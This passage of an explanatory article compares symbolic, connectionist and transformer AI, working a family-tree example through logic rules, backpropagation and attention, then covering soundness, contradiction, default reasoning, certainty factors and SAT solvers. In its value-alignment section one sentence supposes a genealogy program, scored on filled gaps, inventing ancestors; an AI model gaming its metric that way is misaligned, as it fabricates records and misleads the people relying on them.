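# Symbolic, connectionist and transformer AI: strengths and failures compared

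## What are symbolic, connectionist and transformer systems?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds programs for tasks people do by thinking, such as drawing conclusions, recognising objects and using language. Since the 1950s, three kinds of program have led the field, roughly in turn. A symbolic system stores knowledge as explicit statements and applies stated rules to derive answers. A connectionist system is a neural network, a web of simple numerical units that stores knowledge in the learned strengths of the connections between them. A transformer is a later kind of neural network in which each position in a sequence (roughly, each word of a text) draws information from other positions through an operation called attention. Today's chat assistants are language models, systems that assign probabilities to the next piece of text, and nearly all of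 them are transformers.

Symbolic, connectionist and transformer systems differ most clearly in how they get from a question to an answer. All three can be compared on the same example: "Anna is Ben's mother. Ben is Carla's father. Who is Carla's grandmother?" To answer "Anna", a system must connect the Ben in the first sentence with the Ben in the second.

### Facts and rules

For a symbolic system somebody has to write the two facts in a formal notation and add a rule:

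```
mother(anna, ben)
father(ben, carla)
grandmother(X, Z)  if  mother(X, Y) and father(Y, Z)
```

The lower-case words name particular people. The capital letters are variables, which can stand for anyone, but each must stand for the same person throughout the rule. The question becomes which W makes grandmother(W, carla) true.

1. The program looks for a rule whose conclusion has the form of the question. It finds the grandmother rule and sets Z to carla, which leaves two conditions to establish, mother(X, Y) and father(Y, carla).
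2. It searches the stored facts for the first condition. The fact mother(anna, ben) fits, with X as anna and Y as ben.
3. Y now stands for ben everywhere in the rule, so the second condition reads father(ben, carla). The store contains that fact.
4. Both conditions hold, and the program returns W = anna.

If the store had also held mother(dora, emil), the program might have tried that first, found no father(emil, carla), and gone back for another candidate. Much of a logic program's work is this kind of search, backing out of dead ends. Connecting the two facts through Ben takes no extra work, because both contain the same symbol and the variable Y carries it from one to the other. The inference would work equally well with any other three names.

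But the rule covers only a father's mother. A mother's mother needs a second rule, and aunts, step-parents and adoptions need more. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off on a larger scale in rule-based language programs. They are transparent by design, but someone has to list the edge cases by hand, which proved unfeasible for all but the smallest domains.

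In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first programs of this kind, proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system combines physical patterns (symbols) into structures (expressions) and has processes that produce new expressions from old ones. The three lines above are expressions, and the matching and searching are processes. According to Newell and Simon, such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligent action. Sufficiency means that a machine could be intelligent by manipulating symbols alone, and necessity means that anything intelligent, including a human being, must manipulate symbols. A machine that acted intelligently without symbols would refute necessity, whereas decades of disappointing symbolic programs would only make sufficiency look less likely. The hypothesis also needs a fairly strict definition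 of a symbol, as something with a recognisable meaning, like `ben`. If every number inside a computer counts as a symbol, then neural networks are symbol systems too, and little remains of the hypothesis except the claim that a digital machine could be intelligent.

### Weights and backpropagation

A connectionist system consists of units, each with a level of activity, and connections, each with a number called a weight. It contains no lines like mother(anna, ben). Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out the version that later work built on. Each unit multiplies the activity of every unit that feeds it by the connection's weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It converts this total, x, to a number between 0 and 1 with the function y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For example, a unit might have three inputs with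 activities 1, 0 and 1, weights 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6, and a bias of −0.4. Its total is 0.8 + 0 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.0, and its output is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73.

A network learns by finding good weights, using a procedure called backpropagation. The procedure starts with small random weights, runs the examples through the network and measures the error, which is half the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs, summed over the output units and the examples. It then calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the error, and adjusts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

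Suppose the unit above should have produced 1. The slope of the error with respect to its output is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27. The slope of the squeezing function is y(1 − y), or about 0.20, and the product of the two slopes is about −0.053. The slope for each weight is this product times the input on that connection, so it is −0.053 for the first and third weights and zero for the second, whose input was 0. With a step size of 1, the first weight rises from 0.8 to 0.853, the third from 0.6 to 0.653 and the bias from −0.4 to −0.347. The same input now produces 0.76, and training repeats this kind of small adjustment many times.

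That calculation works only for output units, because the training example gives desired values only for them. Hidden units lie between input and output, and each affects the error only through the units above it, so its slope is the sum of their slopes, each multiplied by the connecting weight. The algorithm therefore starts at the top layer and works down one layer at a time, which is why it is called backpropagation. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

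Rumelhart and colleagues showed why hidden units are useful by training a network to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its centre. No single input is evidence either way, so direct connections from input to output cannot do the task. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, the network had learned a solution with just two hidden units. Inputs at mirrored positions had equal and opposite weights, so their effects cancelled to zero when the row was symmetrical. Earlier networks called perceptrons also had feature detectors between input and output, but people had fixed those by hand.

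Their other main example was a network about families, which Hinton (1986) describes more fully in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*. It covers two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and twelve relations: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The trees yield 104 facts, each written as a triple of person, relation and person. The network receives the first two terms of a triple and has to activate the unit for the third. If the input is "Colin" and "aunt", two output units should come on, because Colin has two aunts.

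The input has one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relations. This coding deliberately gives no hint that any two people have anything in common. Each of the two input groups feeds its own set of 6 units, and both sets feed a central layer of 12. That layer feeds another 6 units, which drive the 24 output units. Hinton trained the network twice, from different random weights, each time making 1,500 passes through 100 of the triples and keeping four for testing. One run got all four test cases right and the other got three. An answer counted as right if activity was above 0.5 for the correct output units and below 0.5 for all the others. The shorter account by Rumelhart and colleagues reports only that the network generalised correctly to the four.

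In total, the network got seven out of eight right, on a test that left out under 4 per cent of the facts. It had more difficulty when many triples were missing from its training. In *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2001) later used a different way of learning the representations and reported better generalisation on family relationships than any previously published method.

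The network learned features that were not explicit in the training data. Of the six units that encoded the first person, one mostly separated English from Italian. Another tracked generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and a third tracked the branch of the family. No unit encoded the first person's sex, which Hinton thought was probably because each relation word already determines the sex of the person in the answer. Most units did not encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar patterns, and what the network learned about one family tended to carry over to the other. Instead of rules, the network used what Hinton called micro-inferences, partial constraints that single out a person when enough of them combine. For example, one unit might respond when the first person is old and the relation requires someone of the same age,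 and then push the answer towards old people.

The 1986 network cannot be asked who Carla's grandmother is, because it has no units for "grandmother", Anna, Ben or Carla. Somebody would have to add them and train the network on further examples. With suitable training, it might then produce the answer in two passes, first that Carla's father is Ben and then that Ben's mother is Anna. But something outside the network would have to carry Ben from the output of the first pass to the input of the second, because the output and input units for Ben are different, with different weights, and nothing in the network identifies them as the same man. Hinton was aware of this problem. He gave a concept different patterns in different roles because this makes it easier to retrieve a whole proposition from part of it, but he conceded that it was then unclear how the John of one proposition is linked to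 the John of another. He proposed a mechanism to translate between the role-specific patterns and a single standard one, but left it out of the family network.

### Tokens and attention

A transformer takes the question as ordinary text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or other symbols. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training, and adds a signal for the token's position, because word order would otherwise be lost. Both occurrences of "Ben" start with the same vector except for the position signal. "Bank" also starts with the same vector whether the sentence is about a river or money, because the model only adds context later, through attention.

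From the vector at each position the model computes three others by multiplying it with learned weight matrices. They are called the query, the key and the value. The model compares a position's query with the keys at the positions it can draw on, and the better the match, the more of that position's value it takes in. For a whole text at once:

```
Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V
```

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position. The product Q Kᵀ contains a match score for every query with every key, calculated by multiplying the two vectors component by component and adding up the results. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the number of components in a key, keeps them from growing so large that learning stalls. Softmax then raises e to each score in a row and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

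This example uses invented numbers and shortens the family question to three tokens: "Anna", the first "Ben" and the second "Ben". Each key has four components, so √d is 2. The query at the second "Ben" is (1, 1, 0, 2).

| Position | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| first Ben | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
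| second Ben | (1, −1, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The result for the second "Ben" is 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.755, 0.335). About two thirds of the weight is on the first "Ben". If an earlier layer had added something like "child of Anna" to the vector of the first "Ben", the second would now have most of that information too. The logic program connects the two by matching identical symbols, while the transformer connects them by degree, through a learned similarity between their vectors. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) still likens this to symbolic computing, because information at one position can direct the model to another, much as a program looks up an address in memory.

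A real model runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel and stacks them in many layers. After each round of attention, a small ordinary neural network updates the vector at each position separately. Researchers can seldom identify a meaning as clear as "child of Anna" from the numbers.

After its last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next, over an enormous body of text. It maximises the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), where uᵢ is the actual token, k is how many earlier tokens the model can see and Θ stands for all the weights. Suppose a text continues "Carla's grandmother is Anna" and the model gives "Anna" a probability of 0.2, whose logarithm is −1.61. If backpropagation adjusts the weights so that the probability becomes 0.5, the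 logarithm rises to −0.69. A mask prevents each position from drawing on later ones, because those include the token to be predicted. The text needs no labels, since it already contains the right answer to every prediction. To generate text, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again. It can answer "Anna" because its weights make "Anna" likely after such a text, without anyone having written a rule about grandmothers.

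This training teaches a model to continue text, not specifically to answer questions. In training from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and their preferences become a reward used to adjust its weights. In reinforcement learning on reasoning, the model attempts problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and training reinforces the attempts that pass.

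The second of these methods underlies today's reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. For Carla, the steps might be that her father is Ben, that Ben's mother is Anna, and that Anna is therefore the grandmother. Each written step becomes part of the model's input, and every later position can attend to it. Hinton's network would have needed outside help to keep the intermediate result, Ben, from one pass to the next, whereas a reasoning model keeps it in the text it writes. However, the steps are still predicted text. The logic program can only draw conclusions that follow from its facts and rule, but a reasoning model, even after good training, is only likely to write a step that follows.

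### Why transformers are a separate case

A transformer is a neural network: it has units and weights, and it learns by backpropagation. Findings about neural networks in general therefore apply to transformers, but findings about the small networks of the 1980s may not. When contrasted with transformers, "connectionist system" means the earlier networks, most of which learned a single task.

Attention is one reason for the separation. Earlier language networks were mostly recurrent, meaning they read one token at a time and used it to update a running summary. Information about early words faded from the summary, and translation networks had to compress a whole sentence into a single vector. Attention was first developed to address these problems. van Duijn and colleagues reproduce a 2015 comparison in which a plain recurrent network's translations got much worse as sentences grew longer,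 while those of a recurrent network with attention maintained their quality. The transformer kept attention but dropped recurrence, so computers could process all the positions of a training text at the same time.

This made much larger models practical, and scale is another reason. The family network had roughly 600 weights, while modern neural networks have up to trillions. Griffiths and colleagues report that large language models are trained on trillions of tokens of text. The kind of text also matters. It includes web pages, books, encyclopaedias, scientific papers and program code, and a model trained on all of it can take on a new task from a description or a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. According to Griffiths and colleagues, some researchers now argue that networks trained this way are different in kind from networks trained from scratch on one problem.

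### From the 1950s to reasoning models

In 1955 and 1956 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt published the perceptron. The symbolic and connectionist approaches are therefore about equally old. Symbolic work dominated until the 1990s. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critique *Perceptrons* (1969) came at the start of a lean period for neural networks, though how far it caused the decline is disputed. The 1970s and 1980s brought expert systems, which applied hundreds of hand-written rules to fields such as medical diagnosis. Backpropagation revived neural networks in 1986, but language processing turned next to statistical programs, which estimated probabilities by counting words in large collections of text and fit neither camp well. Neural networks took the lead only after 2012, when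 one won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, helped by a very large labelled dataset and graphics processors. Attention entered machine translation around 2015, and the transformer followed in 2017. The first GPT model, a transformer trained to predict the next token, appeared in 2018, and by 2020 its much larger successors could pick up tasks from examples in the prompt. From 2022 on, training from human feedback made such models follow instructions. Work published from 2024 on used reinforcement learning with checkable answers and led to today's reasoning models, which increasingly run as agents that use tools and act on the results.

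### Four yardsticks

*Logical consistency* means giving answers that can all be true together, including answers to differently worded versions of one question. A system is inconsistent if it answers that Anna is Carla's grandmother but that Carla is not Anna's granddaughter. Consistent answers can still be false. For example, if somebody mistakenly enters Dora instead of Anna as Ben's mother, the logic program will always give Dora as Carla's grandmother.

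*Fluency* means producing grammatical, natural and fitting language, whether or not it is true. A well-written paragraph about the wrong grandmother is fluent, while the correct answer "W = anna" is not.

*Referential reliability* is how dependably a system's names, citations and descriptions pick out the right existing thing. It depends partly on grounding, whatever connects the symbols or vectors inside a system to things in the world. The three-line program has very little grounding. If we replaced `anna` with `p17` throughout, every step of the derivation would still work. The program's users know that `anna` stands for a particular woman, but the program does not contain that information.

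*Value alignment* is the degree to which a system pursues what its designers, its users and the people it affects want. For example, if a company scores a genealogy program by how many gaps in a family tree it fills, the program may invent ancestors for whom there is no record.

These systems are hard to compare because they have rarely faced the same task with the same data and computing power. When a transformer does better than a network from the 1980s, the cause may be attention, the extra data or the later rounds of training, and Griffiths and colleagues credit recent progress to all of these together. The 2015 translation experiment is closer to a fair test of attention, because both networks were recurrent and attention was the main difference between them. But there are few experiments like it, and they compare neural networks only with each other. Symbolic systems and language models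 are usually given different tasks. A person had already translated "Anna is Ben's mother" into mother(anna, ben) for the logic program, while the transformer had to interpret the sentence as well as reason from it. Neurosymbolic systems often split these two steps, using a neural network to interpret the text and an explicit reasoner to draw conclusions.

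## What does a rule-based reasoner guarantee?

The logic program that named Carla's grandmother could only draw conclusions that followed from its facts and its rule. This provable guarantee is the main thing a symbolic system offers that a neural network lacks. It is narrower than it may seem, because somebody has to supply the premises, and most of what people know about the world does not come as truths without exceptions.

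### Soundness and completeness

*A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) uses the standard definition of entailment, in which a set of sentences entails another sentence if every interpretation that makes the whole set true also makes that sentence true. An interpretation is a way the world might be, described fully enough to settle whether each sentence is true. A reasoner is sound if it derives only what its premises entail, and complete if it can derive everything they entail.

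A rule-based reasoner that starts from true premises and uses only truth-preserving rules will derive only true conclusions. A rule preserves truth if it always produces a true conclusion from true inputs. One such rule is "from P and 'if P then Q', conclude Q". Logicians count "if P then Q" as false only when P is true and Q is false, so if P and "if P then Q" are both true, Q must be true as well. If a derivation from true premises contained a false line, there would be a first false line. It could not be a premise, so a rule must have produced it from earlier lines, which are all true. A truth-preserving rule cannot produce a false line from true ones, so the derivation contains no false lines. This holds for any subject matter and any number of steps.

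An incomplete reasoner may still be sound, even though it fails to answer some questions that its premises settle. Levesque and Brachman give the extreme case of a program that only looks up stored sentences. If it has stored "q or p", it will fail when asked about "p or q".

If a sound reasoner's premises don't contradict each other, neither do its conclusions, because some interpretation makes all the premises true, and everything the reasoner derives is true in that interpretation too. But soundness alone doesn't ensure the same answer to two wordings of one question, as the lookup program shows. For that, the reasoner must also be complete, at least for questions of the relevant kind.

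### When the premises contradict each other

Suppose one person enters in a family database that Anna is Ben's mother, and another enters that she is not. Ordinary logic now allows a proof of anything whatsoever:

1. Anna is Ben's mother. (stored)
2. Anna is Ben's mother, or Paris is in Spain. (from 1, because an "or" sentence is true if either part is)
3. Paris is in Spain. (from 2 and the stored sentence that Anna is not Ben's mother)

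Logicians call this explosion. Every step is valid and the proof of soundness still holds, but soundness guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are all true, and contradictory premises never are. Copeland explains in *CYC* that such premises entail every conclusion because there is no possible world where they are true, and therefore none where they are true and the conclusion is false. The three-line family program happens to be safe because its notation cannot state that something is false, but larger systems usually need negative statements.

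Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, faced this problem on a large scale. Copeland describes one of its defences, a truth maintenance system. When Cyc detects a contradiction, this system traces the conflicting conclusions back to their premises and rejects one of the premises if it can. The choice relies partly on what the people who entered the knowledge said about which premises are least likely to turn out false.

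The other defence is to keep conflicting statements apart. In *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, Lenat (1998) recalls that it became harder and harder to fit every fact and rule into one "flat" world. In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, his team divided it into hundreds of contexts, also called microtheories. A context consists of some assumptions and the statements that hold under them. "Vampires exist" can be true in a context for the novel *Dracula* and false in one for the real nineteenth century. According to *Microtheories*, each context must be consistent, but the whole set need not be. A program that reasons inside one context at a time never has both contradictory statements available, so it cannot carry out the three-line proof.

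But a context is of little use if it can't draw on knowledge held elsewhere, and Lenat admits that the first version handled this badly. Importing statements from one context to another took so much computation that Cyc allowed it only in trivial cases. If one context contained "if P then Q" and another contained P, a user asking in a third might never get Q. Contexts therefore protected Cyc from explosion but made its reasoning less complete. It was also hard to decide which context a statement or a question belonged in. Lenat proposed locating every statement along twelve dimensions, such as time, place and culture, so that the system would need less computation to work out where each one applied.

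A more radical response is to change the logic so that contradictions no longer entail everything. Such logics, called paraconsistent, have to block the three-line proof somewhere. Copeland notes that they typically give up either disjunctive syllogism or the transitivity of implication. Disjunctive syllogism is the step from "X or Y" and "not X" to Y, which produced line 3. People use this step all the time. For example, if the keys are in the car or the kitchen, and they aren't in the car, they are in the kitchen. Transitivity allows a reasoner to chain steps together. Copeland worries that what remains may be intolerably weak, because removing one principle from a logic usually removes others too.

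### Rules with exceptions

Contradictions can also arise from statements people would normally make. Suppose a program contains "all birds fly", "all penguins are birds" and "no penguin flies". These three are compatible only if there are no penguins. Once somebody adds "Tweety is a penguin", the program can prove both that Tweety flies and that she does not.

Changing the rule to "all birds except penguins fly" still misses other exceptions, such as ostriches, chicks and birds with broken wings. Even with a complete list of exceptions, the program could not conclude that a newly mentioned bird flies until it had proved that none of them applied. People instead assume that a bird flies unless they have some reason to think otherwise.

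Classical logic can't express this habit because it is monotonic, meaning that new premises never remove an old conclusion. If a sentence is true in every interpretation that fits the premises, an extra premise only reduces the number of interpretations to check. Around 1980 several researchers therefore developed nonmonotonic logics, in which a reasoner can retract conclusions. Raymond Reiter's version adds default rules such as "if x is a bird, and it is consistent to assume that x flies, conclude that x flies". With this rule in place of "all birds fly", the example goes as follows:

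1. The program has only the fact that Tweety is a bird. Nothing rules out her flying, so it concludes that she flies.
2. Somebody adds that Tweety is a penguin. Together with "no penguin flies", this proves that she does not fly.
3. It is no longer consistent to assume that she flies, so the default rule stops applying and the program withdraws its earlier conclusion.

At step 1 the program reached a false conclusion from a true premise, so it no longer guarantees that true premises lead to true conclusions. John McCarthy's method, circumscription, can provide a weaker guarantee that a conclusion holds in every interpretation that keeps abnormality to a minimum. This helps only if those interpretations are the ones people have in mind. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) examines whether they are.

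They chose a use that researchers had long expected these logics to handle, which was solving the frame problem. If John wakes up and then eats breakfast, classical logic doesn't imply that he is still awake unless an axiom says that breakfast doesn't put people to sleep. Describing a whole morning would take a very large number of such axioms. McCarthy proposed a single axiom instead, that facts persist through events unless something is abnormal, combined with circumscription to minimise the abnormalities.

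Hanks and McDermott applied this to what researchers now call the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive at the start. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. The axioms state that loading makes the gun loaded and that a shot from a loaded gun kills, which counts as an abnormality because being alive fails to persist. They list no effects of waiting. Two interpretations turn out to be minimal:

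| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead, gun loaded | Being alive does not persist through the shot |
| Unintended | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded | alive, gun unloaded | Being loaded does not persist through the wait |

Neither interpretation can be improved on, because the shot causes an abnormality if the gun is still loaded after the wait, and the wait causes one if it isn't. The logic allows only conclusions that hold in both interpretations, so all that follows about the person's fate is that they are dead or alive. Reiter instead viewed default reasoning as choosing one coherent set of conclusions and reasoning within it until new information forces a change. A program that does this might choose the second row and conclude that the person survived because the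 gun somehow became unloaded. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in circumscription, in Reiter's logic and in a logic that McDermott had helped to create.

We reach the intended story by making the normal assumptions in chronological order, and the unintended one by reasoning backwards from the person surviving the shot: the gun was not loaded, so the wait must have unloaded it. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring interpretations in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. This solves the example, but Hanks and McDermott point out that it would give the wrong result if several years passed between loading and shooting, when the gun might well be empty. Baker and Ginsberg's *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989) offered another solution, in which whether a situation is abnormal does not depend on how it came about.

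Hanks and McDermott objected more generally to repairs of this kind. Circumscription was supposed to be a simple addition to logic that would work for any subject. If somebody has to find a special preference for each kind of problem, the preference is the real theory of reasoning and the logic is only a way of writing it down. For example, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc with Lenat, suggested preferring the story with the fewest changes that had no possible cause recorded in Cyc. Copeland replies that this rule no longer selects the right story once somebody adds to Cyc the obvious fact that removing the bullets empties a gun.

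### Putting numbers on rules

MYCIN, an expert system from the mid-1970s for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections, took a different approach to rules that are only mostly true. Its designers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, gave each rule a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how far the evidence should lower or raise belief in the conclusion. Ordinary probability theory seemed impractical because medical researchers lacked the data to estimate the many probabilities it required, even with simplifying assumptions (Adams, 1976, *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*).

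Heckerman gives a worked example in *The Certainty-Factor Model*. Mr Holmes gets a call from his neighbour Watson, a practical joker, who says that Holmes's burglar alarm is sounding. A more reliable neighbour, Mrs Gibbons, says the same. The rule from Watson's call to the alarm has a certainty factor of 0.5 and the rule from Mrs Gibbons's call has 0.9. For two positive factors a and b, the combined factor is a + b − ab:

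```
alarm:     0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95
burglary:  0.99 × 0.95             = 0.94
```

In the first line, each report can be thought of as removing part of the remaining doubt. Watson's call removes half, and Mrs Gibbons's call removes nine tenths of the other half, which leaves 0.05. The second line multiplies the resulting certainty by 0.99, the factor for the rule from alarm to burglary.

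But the first step treats the two reports as separate evidence. Heckerman shows that the formula assumes pieces of evidence are independent both among cases where the conclusion is true and among cases where it is false. He gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands had died after the Chernobyl disaster. If each report had a factor of 0.5, two together would give 0.75 and three would give 0.875. The formula would give the same result if all three reporters had relied on a single telephone interview, even though the second and third reports should then add very little.

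Chaining rules causes similar trouble. Suppose Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off his alarm. This should make him more confident that the alarm sounded and less confident that there was a burglary. The certainty-factor model raises his confidence in both, because it applies the rule "if alarm then burglary" in the same way whatever the reason for believing the alarm sounded. Heckerman traces the error to treating uncertain rules like logical ones. If two lines are parallel, they don't meet, regardless of how anyone found out that they are parallel or what else is true, but uncertain rules seldom work that way. In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) he had already concluded that the model's assumptions are "rarely true in practical applications".

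Adams also found that a program that ranks diagnoses by certainty factor can put a less probable one on top, because the factor measures the change in belief. Suppose evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first disease is still more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.5 and the other's is 0.75. MYCIN nevertheless performed well, which Adams thought was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. Shortliffe himself later moved away from certainty factors. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman recommend networks that represent which propositions depend directly on which others and that calculate with ordinary probabilities.

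### The price in computation

Even when the premises are certain, consistent and without exceptions, working out what follows from them can take far too long. The most direct method is to try every assignment of "true" or "false" to the basic statements and check that the conclusion holds whenever the premises do. For n statements there are 2ⁿ assignments. Ten statements give 1,024, thirty give about a billion, and three hundred give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Better methods can usually skip most of these assignments, but computer scientists strongly believe that no method is fast in every case.

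First-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there is" to propositional logic, gives a weaker guarantee. It has complete proof methods, so a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any sentence the premises entail. If the premises do not entail the sentence, the search may run forever. The problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether a proof exists.

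Levesque and Brachman argue that this computational difficulty comes from what a language allows people to leave unsaid. "Bill or George is a parent of Sue" is useful because the speaker need not know which. But a reasoner then has to cover both possibilities, and thirty independent either-or statements create about a billion combinations. An ordinary database avoids the difficulty by forbidding such statements. If it lists two computer science courses, it can answer "how many?" by counting, as long as its users accept that the list is complete and that the two names stand for different courses. But it cannot record that at least one of two further courses belongs to computer science. A reasoner that can accept this statement has to work through cases as well as count.

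A very small increase in a language's expressiveness can make reasoning much harder. Levesque and Brachman studied a simple language, without "or" or "not", for descriptions like "person whose every friend is a doctor". The reasoner had to decide whether one description automatically covers another. In a reduced version of the language, the time needed grew at worst with the square of the length of the descriptions. Adding one operator, which narrows a relation such as "friend" to "male friend", made the task as hard as deciding entailment by truth assignments.

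They don't conclude that the simpler language is better. A mathematician working on an open problem might wait months for a proof, but a robot that needs to know whether it is raining can't wait that long. Some systems give up completeness and keep the richer language. Copeland notes that Cyc's general inference mechanism was complete only for a restricted class of sentences. Given that one of two things caused an event, but not which one, Cyc might be unable to prove that something caused it.

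### What solvers manage in practice

Levesque and Brachman acknowledged that their results concerned the worst case and that a theorem prover might work quite well on many real questions. Provers have since performed better in practice than the worst case would suggest, especially SAT solvers. A SAT solver looks for a truth assignment that makes a formula true, or proves that there is none. To check whether premises entail a conclusion, a user gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If no assignment makes them all true, the conclusion follows.

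Modern solvers guess whether one statement is true, work out what follows, and repeat until they find a solution or reach a contradiction. After a contradiction, they identify the guesses that caused it and add a rule forbidding that combination. If only two guesses out of three hundred caused the contradiction, the new rule eliminates a quarter of all assignments. These solvers routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables from chip and software verification, because such formulas tend to be highly structured.

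In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to answer the open mathematical question of whether one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible up to n = 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on. The number of possible colourings for n = 7,825 has 2,356 digits, yet the computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. A separate program checked the proof, which took up nearly 200 terabytes.

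SAT solvers can still take exponential time in the worst case. Eleven pigeons obviously cannot fit into ten holes with one pigeon each, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that for formulas of this kind, proofs by resolution, the form of reasoning on which standard SAT solvers rely, grow exponentially with the number of holes. A standard solver can fail on a version with a few hundred variables yet handle a vastly larger formula from a chip design. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers add knowledge of arithmetic and other subjects. They can determine, for instance, that no whole numbers satisfy x > 3, y > x and y < 5. On some harder questions they return "unknown" or run out of time. Levesque and Brachman regarded this kind of failure as much less serious than a "yes" that should have been a "no".

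### Valid inference and true belief

One of Levesque and Brachman's example programs contains the line colour(sky, yellow), so it gives a false answer by a valid inference, as the family program did when Dora was entered by mistake. They say in a footnote that AI researchers call the contents of such a program "knowledge" without requiring them to be true, and that "belief" might be a better word.

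A sound reasoner can reach a true conclusion from false premises. From "the sky is yellow" and "nothing yellow is green" it follows that the sky is not green, which is correct. Soundness provides a way to trace errors. If a sound reasoner reaches a false conclusion, at least one of the premises it used must be false, and the derivation shows every premise that needs checking.

Someone still has to find out which premise is false and what should replace it. Further derivation won't correct colour(sky, yellow), for example; someone has to look at the sky. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, count this among the reasons the purely logical programme fell short: in almost every application, the available knowledge was incomplete, and it was hard to assert anything as true without qualification.

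## Can a trained network follow a rule in new cases?

A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to write down its premises and rules. The grandmother rule works for any three people, but a network that does well on its training examples may not follow the rule in a new case. Hinton's family network did well on its few test cases, but those involved people it had already learned about from other facts.

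### The systematicity argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought that this was a basic weakness of connectionist theories of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This pattern is too widespread to be a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to name a mechanism that produces it.
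3. In a symbolic system, both thoughts consist of the same parts, combined by the same rule. A system that can build one can therefore build the other.
4. In a connectionist network, a thought is a node with no internal parts. A network may handle both thoughts, but only if somebody happens to have wired or trained it that way.
5. At the level of thoughts, then, the mind is not a connectionist network, although the brain might use a network to implement a symbolic system.

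Fodor and Pylyshyn compare the network to someone learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps. The same problem arises with inference. A network might infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", because each premise is a separate node with its own connections.

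Hinton's way of coding roles was one of their targets. If John-as-lover and John-as-loved are two separate features, they have no more in common within the network than John-as-lover and "has a handle".

Premise 3 is slightly too strong, since a programmer could write a rule that allows only John to be the subject of "loves". Fodor and Pylyshyn claim more carefully that a symbolic theory produces such gaps only if it is specially designed to, whereas we should expect them in a network. Premise 4 drew more criticism. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already tried many times to give networks structured representations.

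### Binding a role to a filler

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, developed the best-known of these attempts. He had earlier suggested that a network would represent coffee differently in "can with coffee" and "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that reasoning needs parts that keep the same meaning. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference works only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

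Smolensky's tensor products let a network combine stable parts without losing track of which part plays which role. Suppose the vector for John is (1, 2) and the vector for the girl is (3, 1). Simply adding them gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom. Smolensky instead gives each role a vector too, say (0.6, 0.8) for the lover and (0.8, −0.6) for the loved. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every component of one by every component of the other, which gives a small grid of numbers. It then adds the grids together:

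```
John as lover         0.6    0.8
                      1.2    1.6

the girl as loved     2.4   −1.8
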